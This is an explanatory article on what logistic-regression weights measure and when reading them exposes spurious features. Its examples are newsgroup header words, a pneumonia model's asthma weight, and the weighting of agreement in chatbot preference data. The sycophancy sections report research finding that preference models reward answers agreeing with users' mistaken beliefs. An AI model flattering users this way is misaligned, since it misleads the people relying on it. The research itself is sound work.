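# Using the size of linear-model weights to flag spurious features

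## What does a weight in a logistic regression measure?

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an email is spam or whether a borrower will default. A fitted model has a weight, or coefficient, for each input, plus a constant. It makes a prediction by multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results to the constant. Anyone can print the weights, so they are a natural first place to look for faults. If a model that is supposed to diagnose pneumonia from symptoms puts its largest weight on the hospital's postcode, most people will suspect a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease and may not hold elsewhere. That suspicion is often reasonable, but how far the weight supports it depends on what the weight measures.

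### From features to a probability

A feature is a measured property of an example, expressed as a number, and the label is the outcome to predict. Gerbing (2026), in *Classify*, also calls them predictor variables and the target. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, score a short film review on six features. The review has three positive words, two negative words, at least one "no" (which counts as 1), three first- or second-person pronouns and no exclamation mark; the sixth feature is the logarithm of its length, 4.19. With made-up weights and a constant of 0.1, the sum is

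2.5×3 − 5.0×2 − 1.2×1 + 0.5×3 + 2.0×0 + 0.7×4.19 + 0.1 = 0.83.

Logistic regression treats this sum as the log-odds of the label. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.386, and a probability of 0.2 gives −1.386. The reason for the detour, according to UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?*, a statistics tutorial, is that a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, which makes it awkward to model directly, whereas log-odds can take any value. In general, for features x₁ to xₖ with weights w₁ to wₖ and a constant b,

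log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ.

The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns log-odds z back into a probability. For the film review, z is 0.83, so the model gives the review a 70% chance of being positive.

Training looks for the weights that give the lowest average log loss (or cross-entropy) over all the training examples. The log loss for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The model gave the film review a 0.70 probability of being positive, so the loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36 if the review is positive and −ln 0.30 = 1.2 if it is negative. The average loss is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the lowest one.

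Training can also include a penalty on large weights, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

average log loss + λ₁(|w₁| + … + |wₖ|) + λ₂(w₁² + … + wₖ²).

The first extra term is the L1 penalty and the second is the L2 penalty, and the user sets their strengths, λ₁ and λ₂. The L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so it leaves many weights at exactly zero. The L2 penalty pulls each weight in proportion to its size, so it shrinks large weights more than small ones and rarely sets any to exactly zero. *LogisticRegression* in the Python library scikit-learn applies an L2 penalty by default, so anyone who keeps the default settings gets shrunken weights.

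### One unit more of a feature

If feature j increases by one unit and every other feature stays the same, the only term in the sum that changes is wⱼxⱼ, which becomes wⱼ(xⱼ + 1). The log-odds therefore change by wⱼ. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the number inside it, so the odds are multiplied by exp(wⱼ).

UCLA fits a model to 200 students, 49 of them in an honours class, with the mathematics score as the only feature. The weight is 0.156. Since exp(0.156) is 1.17, each extra point raises the odds of being in the honours class by about 17%, whether the student's score was 40 or 70. The change in probability depends on the starting probability. One extra point moves a student from 50% to about 54%, but from 90% to only about 91%.

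A feature's weight depends on which other features are held fixed. When the tutorial adds reading score and sex to the model, the weight on mathematics falls to 0.123, because it now compares students with the same reading score and sex. Sometimes the other features cannot all be held fixed. Another version of the model contains sex, mathematics score and their product, and nobody can change a student's sex in that model while keeping the product fixed. The weight on being female is then −2.90, compared with +0.59 when sex was the only feature. The negative weight does not mean that female students are less likely to be in the honours class, because it applies only to a mathematics score of zero, and no one in the sample scored below 30. At a score of 50, the two terms that involve sex add up to +0.45.

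A weight measures how much the log-odds change in a particular model when one feature increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. Jurafsky and Martin give the looser, more common reading that a weight represents "how important that input feature is" to the decision. In their example, the count of negative words has a weight of −5.0 and the count of positive words has a weight of 2.5, so negative words are about twice as important. That comparison is fair when the two counts vary by similar amounts, but it would mislead if one feature were a count of words and the other a count of pages.

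### Spurious, genuine, leaked and proxy features

A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task, so the correlation may not hold when the model is used. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the example of the name "Spielberg", which appears often in positive film reviews because many of his films were well received. The name expresses no opinion, so a classifier that relies on it could misclassify a negative review of a new Spielberg film.

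A genuine feature is one that should determine the label in the intended task, such as "wonderful" in the same reviews. Wang and Culotta count a word as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the choice of label, and they ask human annotators to judge which words qualify.

Some features predict the label suspiciously well because they are leaks. A leak contains the label itself, or information that will not exist yet when someone needs the prediction. For example, if the labels came from reviewers' scores and some reviews end with "9/10", those characters are a leak.

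A proxy predicts the label because it correlates with another feature, which may or may not be in the data. For example, shoe size predicts how well a child reads because older children have bigger feet and tend to read better. "Spielberg" is also a proxy, since it correlates with the quality of the film, so the categories overlap.

The field still lacks a unified formal definition of "spurious", as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out, so the term is less settled than this list suggests. In statistics it means non-causal, but that is a poor guide to which correlations worry people who build models. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tide correlates with how bright the night is because both follow the phase of the moon.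 Neither causes the other, but the relation is stable and a tide forecaster could reasonably use it.

Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers object to in spurious features, counting a paper under several headings where needed. Failure to generalise to new data came up in 44% of the papers, irrelevance to the task in 36%, social or ethical harm in 28%, and being unlike what a human would use in 18%. Only 4% relied on causality. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that used a metal token which technicians place in the corner of chest X-rays. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position correlated with how common the disease was. The first four objections all apply to this detector, but they would not all lead to the same fix.

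Two recent formal definitions disagree about whether a feature can be spurious if it still helps predict the label once the model is in use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a feature's correlation with the label as spurious if the feature is not among those relevant to solving the task in the intended way. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the label beyond the core features during training, but adds none once the model is in use. In a model that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds, the water behind a duck is spurious under the first definition but not under the second, as long as people use the model on ordinary photographs, in which ducks still mostly sit on water. We can address both concerns by defining a spurious feature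 by the intended task and treating failure in use as the risk.

### Reliance, association and spuriousness

Someone who calls a feature spurious because its weight is large is making three claims. The first, *reliance*, is that the model's output changes considerably when the feature varies over the values it takes. The second, *association*, is that the feature and the label are statistically associated in the data. The third, *spuriousness*, is a claim about the intended task and about data that nobody has collected yet.

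The weight wⱼ in a logistic regression is the change in log-odds for a one-unit increase in feature j, whatever the values of the other features. In a neural network, by contrast, the effect of one input can depend on all the others. The weight doesn't account for how much the feature varies in practice. Multiplying it by the feature's standard deviation gives the per-SD weight, which is the change in log-odds for a typical-sized change in the feature. In the honours-class model with three features, the weight on being female (0.98) is eight times the weight on mathematics (0.123). But test scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the female indicator has one of about 0.5, so the per-SD weight is larger for mathematics (roughly 1.23) than for being female (roughly 0.49).

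The same sum works for a single prediction. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) credits each feature of a linear model with its weight times the difference between its value and the average. The paper tests this on a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults, by setting up to ten of each applicant's features to their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. Ranking features by this credit lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster than ranking them by a method that shares credit among correlated features. An applicant who wants to know what would change this model's prediction should therefore start from the weights.

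"Reliance" sometimes means how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature, which the weights and spread do not determine. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines model reliance as the expected loss after scrambling a feature, divided by the expected loss before. A value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. For a linear model with squared-error loss, the paper derives a formula that includes the weights, the feature's covariance with the label and with the other features, and the model's overall error. Changing the labels therefore changes the model's reliance on a feature, even though the model's computation stays the same.

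Weights are less suited to measuring association. Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but they deliberately left out body mass index, so the model's reliance on it is zero. Yet body mass index correlates with features the model does use, so the credit-sharing method gives it some of the credit. They point out that a model can therefore depend implicitly on a sensitive attribute that its designers explicitly excluded.

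A further experiment simulated patients' response to a drug so that 40 genes out of 1,000 determined it, and fitted a linear model with an L1 penalty to the data. Such a model tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by how much the model used them recovered fewer of the true 40 than a ranking that shared credit among correlated genes. A biologist wants to know which genes determine the response, and a list of the genes that one model uses doesn't answer that question.

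A weight is even less a measure of spuriousness, because the evidence that a feature is spurious may not be in the training data at all. Test data from the same source may not reveal it either. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for regression which implies that spurious correlations can *improve* performance on data like the training data. Tanaka and colleagues show how much a test on such data can miss. Their models use features of a mathematical problem to predict which of two search algorithms will do better on it. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they compare, so stretching the values without reordering them does not change the right prediction. The model with all the features had an R² of 0.85 on ordinary test problems (1 would be perfect prediction) but only 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching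 cannot affect scored 0.45 on both. To find the fault, the researchers had to know which changes should not matter, and a list of weights does not include that information.

### Two cues, worked in full

A small example shows how the three claims differ. Each data point has a label, +1 or −1, with both labels equally common, and two cues, A and B, which are also +1 or −1. Cue A matches the label 80% of the time and cue B 90% of the time. The cues are independent given the label, so A is no more likely to be wrong when B is wrong than when B is right.

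By Bayes' rule, the odds of the label +1 after seeing both cues are the prior odds multiplied by one ratio for each cue:

odds = [P(+1)/P(−1)] × [P(A | +1)/P(A | −1)] × [P(B | +1)/P(B | −1)].

The first factor is 1, since the labels are balanced. If A is +1, the second factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and if A is −1 it is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Its logarithm is therefore ln 4 or −ln 4, which is the same as A × ln 4. The ratio for B is 0.9/0.1 = 9 or its inverse, with logarithm B × ln 9. Altogether

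log-odds = A ln 4 + B ln 9 = 1.39 A + 2.20 B.

This is already a logistic regression, with a constant of zero and weights of 1.39 and 2.20. Average log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so training without a penalty will arrive at these weights, given enough data.

| Cue A | Cue B | Log-odds of +1 | Odds of +1 | Probability of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3.58 | 36 | 97.3% |
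| −1 | +1 | 0.81 | 9/4 | 69.2% |
| +1 | −1 | −0.81 | 4/9 | 30.8% |
| −1 | −1 | −3.58 | 1/36 | 2.7% |

In this set-up, a cue that is right with probability r gets a weight of ln(r/(1 − r)), so the more reliable cue always has the larger weight. This depends on the two cues having the same coding and spread, on their errors being independent, and on no penalty shrinking the weights.

The weights also give the model's reliance on each cue exactly, measured as the change in log-odds when the cue flips. Flipping A from −1 to +1 is a change of two units and moves the log-odds by 2.77, while flipping B moves them by 4.39. The model's accuracy, however, relies only on B. B outweighs A when the two disagree, so the model's yes-or-no answers always follow B and are right 90% of the time. Scrambling A changes none of these answers, but it makes the probabilities worse, raising the average log loss from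 0.25 to 0.42. Scrambling B raises it to 0.88 and cuts accuracy to 50%.

For example, the task might be to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs by the bird itself. If A is the bird's shape, which is often hard to make out, and B is whether there is water in the background, the spurious feature has the larger weight. If B is the shape and A is the background, the genuine feature has the larger weight. The rows of the training data, the table of probabilities and the two weights are the same in both cases. Changing only the task can also change which feature is spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes of this same example that if the aim were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's characteristics the spurious one.

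Suppose we test the model on new photographs in which the background matches the label only half the time. Accuracy stays at 90% if the background is cue A but drops to 50% if it is cue B, although a model that used only the bird's shape would still be right 80% of the time.

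## When has reading the weights exposed a spurious feature?

The two-cue model has the same weights whether the spurious cue is A or B, so whoever reads them has to know what the task should depend on. People with that knowledge have found real faults by reading the weights of text classifiers, a model of patients' risk of death, and two models that predict which chatbot answers people or AI systems prefer.

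### Names and headers in 20 Newsgroups

The 20 Newsgroups dataset contains about 18,000 posts from 20 discussion groups on Usenet, a network of forums that predates the web. Scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* trains a ridge classifier to tell which group a post came from, using 2,034 posts from four of the groups, on atheism, religion, computer graphics and space. A ridge classifier is a linear model with an L2 penalty that minimises squared error instead of log loss. This one has 7,831 weights for each group, one per word. To find the most influential words, the example multiplies each weight by the word's average value in the training posts, so a word has to be fairly common as well as heavily weighted to rank near the top.

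The top five words for space are "space", "nasa", "orbit", "moon" and "access", most of which make sense. For atheism they are "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". The developers printed the first post containing "caltech" and found the word in an email address, in a passage quoted from a man called Keith who was posting from Caltech, so "keith" and "caltech" are both proxies for one participant in the group's arguments.

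Recognizing these words as spurious took only some knowledge of how a Usenet message is laid out, not statistics. A message has headers at the top, often a signature at the bottom, and quotations from earlier messages in between. scikit-learn has an option to strip all three. According to *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, the note attached to the code change that introduced this option, three of the most informative features for many classifiers were "nntp", "posting" and "host". They come from the NNTP-Posting-Host header, which is more frequent in some groups than in others. Such metadata would be useless for identifying topics outside these newsgroups in 1993.

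scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* gives figures for naive Bayes, another linear classifier, on the same four groups. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.88 on complete test posts. It fell to 0.77 when the developers stripped headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts, and it stayed at 0.77 when they retrained the classifier on stripped posts. So the classifier did rely on this material, although probably not all of the drop is due to shortcuts, since quotations also contain words about the topic. Removing the shortcuts didn't make the classifier any better at this test. It made the score a more realistic estimate of how well the classifier recognises topics.

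The naive Bayes weights also show how a list of top words can mislead. "Edu" and "com" are in the top ten for all four groups. In naive Bayes, a word's weight for a group reflects how common the word is in that group, but only differences in its weight between groups affect the decision. A word can therefore rank high in every group and do little to separate them.

After stripping, the ridge classifier's top words for atheism were "don" (what the software keeps of "don't"), "people", "say", "religion" and "post". These are better, but only "religion" is obviously about the topic. The developers call the filtering far from perfect.

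### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's methods produced if-then rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. A logistic regression on the data had the same fault, because its weight on asthma was negative.

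Anyone with medical knowledge would have seen this as backwards, but the data were accurate. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that a smaller share of them died than in the general population. Caruana and colleagues state this explanation as fact, but *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-authored, describes it as what researchers suspect. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference talk abstract, says asthmatics have less risk "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home, depriving them of the treatment that had made them low-risk.

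The fault was visible in the sign of the asthma weight rather than its size. Cancer raises the predicted risk considerably, and nobody objected because cancer should raise it. A negative weight on asthma would have been wrong however small it was, and a screen that flagged only the largest weights might have missed it.

The researchers could fix the logistic regression by changing the asthma weight by hand to zero or a positive number. The project's neural networks were more accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor). The researchers could have repaired the networks too, for example by removing the asthma feature and retraining. But they chose logistic regression for use on patients, despite its lower accuracy, because they could not tell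 what else was wrong with the networks. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might rate pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients with a more flexible model. It replaces each wⱼxⱼ in the log-odds with a curve fⱼ(xⱼ) that doctors can view on a graph, and adds ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause for lung disease and chest pain, but said they would remove or edit those two terms only if further investigation supported the suspicion. Another graph showed a lower predicted risk for patients whose blood urea wasn't measured, presumably because doctors don't order the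 test for people who look healthy.

Whether the asthma weight is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana's slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get, and the negative weight is correct for that purpose.

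Wang, Kale and colleagues have since made such edits easier by building a tool that lets physicians redraw a model's curves themselves. A physician on the team used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had been delaying treatment to see whether fever medicine worked, so the physician flattened the dip. The tool shows how each edit changes accuracy, overall and for subgroups, which helps to catch careless edits. Those measurements can't show whether an edit like the one for asthma is right, because the validation data reflect the same treatment decisions as the training data, and a correct edit may well lower the measured accuracy.

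### Agreement in human preference data

AI companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used logistic regression to find out what those judgements reward. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a dataset of human preferences collected by the AI company Anthropic, and had the language model GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features. The questions included which answer was more truthful, which was more polite, and which agreed better with the beliefs that the user had stated. Each feature is +1 if answer A has more of the quality, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are level. The model is

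log-odds that people prefer A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃,

with no constant, so two answers that are level on everything have equal chances.

The regression was Bayesian, so Sharma and colleagues started with a probability distribution for each weight and updated it with the data. The starting distribution was a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a density proportional to exp(−|w|/0.01). The negative logarithm of that density is 100|w| plus a constant, so the most probable weights minimise the total log loss plus an L1 penalty of 100(|w₁| + … + |w₂₃|). Sharma and colleagues reported the median and a range of plausible values for each weight. The range shows how uncertain the weight is, which a plain list of fitted weights doesn't show.

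The model predicted 71.3% of held-out preferences correctly, close to the roughly 72% achieved by a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Even the strongest feature moved the probability of being preferred by only about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%, a weight of ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

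The figure for agreement combines two features, agreement with beliefs the user stated and with beliefs the user implied. Sharma and colleagues merged them because the estimates of the two weights were negatively correlated, so they could not reliably divide the effect between the two. This is reasonable, but the ranking therefore compares a pair of features with single ones. The researchers also refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then refitted it repeatedly with one feature removed. Agreement was always one of the most predictive features, but in some of these fits an authoritative tone was more predictive.

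Sharma and colleagues treated agreement as a fault because they think an assistant should be truthful even when the user would rather hear something else. They call the tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways *sycophancy*. Besides running the regression, they tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. That preference model had been trained partly on the same data. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

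Optimising against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds measured, but a version of the model prompted to value truthfulness consistently picked less sycophantic answers. The weight had revealed a real weakness, but it did not predict how training on the preferences would affect sycophancy.

A more recent study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the regression's agreement feature was too broad. It used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare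 chatbots, and only 1.5 points in the Community Alignment dataset. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate. In hh-rlhf, it was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but 3.4 points for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Chatbot Arena voters were less discerning, with a gap of 23.4 points for the same kind of invalid claim.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally like agreement. The gaps they report don't hold the other 22 or so qualities of an answer fixed, so they don't directly contradict the regression. But the regression gives agreement a single weight, averaged over users who were right and users who were wrong, so it doesn't show how much of the reward went to agreeing with users who were right.

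### A wrong sign in a rubric

Anthropic also publishes a constitution, a long document on how its Claude models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to turn this document into a rubric of 329 items that a grader can score separately, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They kept 89, mainly those whose scores varied enough in their experiments to be informative. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a set of candidate answers on these items. Each model then received the full constitution and ranked the same answers.

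To connect the scores to the rankings, the researchers fitted a linear reward model for each of the three. An answer's reward is r = w₁x₁ + … + w₈₉x₈₉, where the x's are its rubric scores, and the probability that it comes first is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the candidates. The same formula, applied to the remaining candidates, gives the probability of each later place. With only two candidates it becomes

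P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

which is a logistic regression on the differences between their scores. The weights therefore mean the same as in Sharma and colleagues' model.

The sycophancy item is more precise than the earlier agreement feature. Because praise can be deserved, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh answer, and scores how far the original answer had moved towards what the user wanted to hear. The item's weight was positive in the model fitted to Gemma's rankings, near zero for Qwen, and negative for GPT-OSS. Again, anyone who has read the constitution can tell from the sign alone that the positive weight is wrong.

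The reason the weight was positive is less clear. Gemma may favour sycophantic answers even when given the constitution. But chance or a correlated item could also have produced the wrong sign, since the 89 weights come from 800 rankings, and only 200 of those are from the task designed to reveal sycophancy.

Gaebler and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they reduced the reward in proportion to the sycophancy score. (They call this a penalty, but it changes the finished reward and is unrelated to the L1 and L2 penalties used in fitting.) They made the same deduction for bending *away* from the user's wishes, to avoid rewarding contrarian answers. Then they picked the highest-reward candidate for each training prompt and trained the models on those answers. To test this, they asked each model to rate a text out of five after the user had said they either liked or disliked it. Larger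 deductions substantially narrowed the difference between the two ratings. This also worked for arguments, although the sycophancy training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores are noisy.

The deduction reduced sycophancy in all three models, including the two whose sycophancy weight had not been positive, so its success doesn't confirm that the positive weight made Gemma sycophantic.

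The second remedy was to refit the reward model so that desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. The two items on political arguments had no constraint. The experiments gave much the same results, and the constrained model's rankings agreed with those of existing neural reward models nearly as well as before. The constraints prevent this kind of fault without anyone having to spot it, provided somebody can give the right sign for each feature in advance, as a doctor could have done for asthma.

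Correcting one weight can still replace one bias with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They reviewed 30 published attempts to remove a bias from preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had gone without another replacing it. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that any behaviour missing from their rubric could become such a substitute.

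### What made these checks work

In each case the features had meaningful names, whether they were words, diagnoses or described behaviours. The same is true of words in film reviews and of length and formatting in Chatbot Arena votes. It is much less true of a neural network's internal activations, which have no names until somebody works out what they represent.

The models with 23, 46 and 89 features also had few enough weights for one person to check whether each sign made sense. The newsgroup classifier had over 31,000, so the developers ranked them by size and looked at the top 20. Size mattered most there, but it also mattered in Sharma and colleagues' regression, where agreement counted for more than most other qualities. In the asthma and rubric cases, the sign was enough to flag the problem.

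Finally, somebody knew from outside the fitted model what the task should depend on. The newsgroup developers knew what an email header was, the pneumonia researchers knew that asthma is dangerous, and Gaebler and colleagues had a written constitution to compare the weights with. This knowledge was weakest in the sycophancy regression, because agreement is sometimes right, and later work has qualified that finding the most.

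People published these cases because the check found something, so we can't use them to estimate how often it does. Nobody counted the odd-looking weights that turned out to be harmless, or the faults that the check missed.

Even so, the check takes so little time and effort that it would be worth running at a low success rate. The ridge classifier trains on the stripped newsgroup posts in about 0.03 seconds, and a few lines of code print its top words. The list covers every feature at once, including those nobody thought to suspect. Probably nobody would have designed a test for the word "keith". Gaebler and colleagues note that most work on biased reward models, by contrast, either targets one chosen bias at a time or needs someone to specify the spurious factor in advance.

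Reading weights also requires no group labels, only the features and labels used to train the model. To compare a bird classifier's errors on waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land, someone has to label the background of every test photograph, so they must already suspect that the classifier relies on the background.

Creating features with readable names can take the most work. The newsgroup posts already consisted of words, but Sharma and colleagues needed GPT-4 to make 345,000 comparisons (23 for each of 15,000 pairs), and Gaebler and colleagues had Gemma give about 2.35 million grades.

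## How do units, rarity and the penalty change the size of a weight?

The newsgroup developers ranked words by weight times average value, not by weight alone. The choice matters because the size of a weight depends on the feature's units and rarity, any penalty used in training, and the other features in the model. Some of these factors change only how the model's weights are written, while others change its predictions.

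### Units

Suppose a model that predicts loan repayment has a weight of 0.0003 on an applicant's capital gains in dollars. Recording the gains in thousands of dollars divides every value by 1,000, so retraining without a penalty gives a weight of 0.3. Weight times value stays the same for every applicant, so the predictions don't change.

In *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, Gelman (2007) reports a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The weight on height is 0.024 if height is measured in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles. A rule that flags every weight above 1 would flag height only when it is measured in miles.

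Most models mix features with different units. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* predicts wages from a 1985 survey of 534 people, using a linear model with a negligible penalty. The largest raw weight is −0.117, for not belonging to a union, while the weight for a year of experience is 0.035. The tutorial describes its weights in dollars per hour, but the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage. If the other features stay the same, being outside a union is therefore associated with a wage about 24% lower, and each year of experience with one about 8% higher.

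Union membership can change by only one unit, whereas experience runs from 0 to 55 years. Multiplying the weights by their features' standard deviations almost reverses their order. The standard deviations and ranges are for the whole survey.

| Feature | Raw weight | Standard deviation | Per-SD weight | Range | Min-max weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in a union | −0.117 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 1 | −0.12 |
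| Years of education | 0.055 | 2.6 | 0.14 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Years of experience | 0.035 | 12.4 | 0.43 | 55 | 1.93 |
| Age in years | −0.031 | 11.7 | −0.36 | 46 | −1.42 |

The last column shows weights after min-max scaling, the other common way to put features on one scale. Min-max scaling subtracts a feature's lowest value and divides by its range, so the feature runs from 0 to 1. The min-max weight is the raw weight times the range, which is the effect of moving from the lowest value in the data to the highest. In this model, min-max and per-SD weights rank the features in the same order, but the weight on experience is 16 times the weight on union membership with min-max scaling and 10 times with per-SD scaling.

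A weakness of min-max weights is that they depend on only the lowest and highest values. If someone had mistyped the 55 years of experience as 110, the range would have doubled, while the standard deviation would have risen by only about 4%. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, point out that the extremes often depend on sample size too. For a normally distributed feature, the range is about 5 standard deviations in a typical sample of 100 and 7.7 in a sample of 10,000. Collecting more data can therefore raise the feature's min-max weight by half, even if the raw weight stays the same. A yes-or-no feature always has a range of 1, so its min-max weight would not rise.

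If half the cases of a yes-or-no feature are "yes", its standard deviation is 0.5, so its per-SD weight describes only half of a change from "no" to "yes". Gelman therefore recommends dividing numerical features by two standard deviations instead of one and leaving yes-or-no features alone. His example is a logistic regression that predicts which New York apartments have rodents. The raw weight for each defect in the apartment, 0.49, is about the same as the weight for Hispanic residents, 0.51. After rescaling, the weight on defects is 1.47, nearly three times the weight for Hispanic residents.

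*The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations* (Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui, 1986) rejected standardised coefficients as measures of effect. Gelman concedes that his own version of standardising does not solve the problems of causal interpretation. Standardised coefficients also depend on the standard deviation, which is a property of the data, not of the model. *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization*, a handout from the University of Notre Dame, compares two hypothetical populations with the same raw coefficients, whose standardised coefficients differ only because one variable varies more in one population than in the other.

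A per-SD weight's dependence on the data is less of a problem when the aim is to measure reliance, because reliance also depends on the values a feature takes. But a per-SD weight from the training data measures how much the model relies on the feature in similar data, and people worry about shortcuts mostly because the model may be used on different data.

Gelman also relays an objection from a 1994 paper by Bring that the standard deviation describes how much a feature varies overall, whereas the weight describes a change with the other features held fixed. In all five survey records that scikit-learn prints, experience equals age minus years of education minus six. If that is true of nearly everyone in the survey, people can't gain another 12 years of experience while their age and education stay the same, so the per-SD weight of 0.43 describes a change that hardly ever happens.

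### Rare features

If a feature is 1 when a word is present and 0 otherwise, a word that appears in a fraction q of texts has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). For a word in 1% of texts this is about 0.10, so a weight of 3 gives a per-SD weight of 3 × 0.10 = 0.30. A cue in half of the texts has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a weight of 1 gives a per-SD weight of 0.50. The cue therefore ranks above the word by per-SD weight, even though its raw weight is smaller.

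Where the word appears, it multiplies the odds by exp(3), or about 20, which raises a probability of 50% to 95%. The cue multiplies the odds by 2.7, which raises 50% to 73%. But out of 10,000 texts, the word affects 100 and the cue affects 5,000, so per-SD weights are the better guide to which features affect the model's predictions most on average. The newsgroup developers' rule favours common features even more strongly, because it multiplies the weight by the feature's average value, which gives 0.03 for the word and 0.50 for the cue.

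Raw weights are the better guide to how badly a shortcut could harm the few people it affects. Suppose the texts are job applications and the word with a weight of −3 is the name of a women's college. The model may treat the 100 applicants whose texts contain it very unfairly, and an average over all 10,000 would largely hide this. Gelman suggests in a footnote that comparing "no" with "yes" could overstate a rare feature's importance. That is true for the model's predictions overall, but not for the people who have the feature.

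The per-SD ranking also depends on the word staying rare. For example, spammers who discover that a word gets messages past a filter can put it in every message they send. If the word spreads from 1% of texts to half of them, its per-SD weight rises from 0.30 to 1.50, three times that of the cue, even though the model is unchanged.

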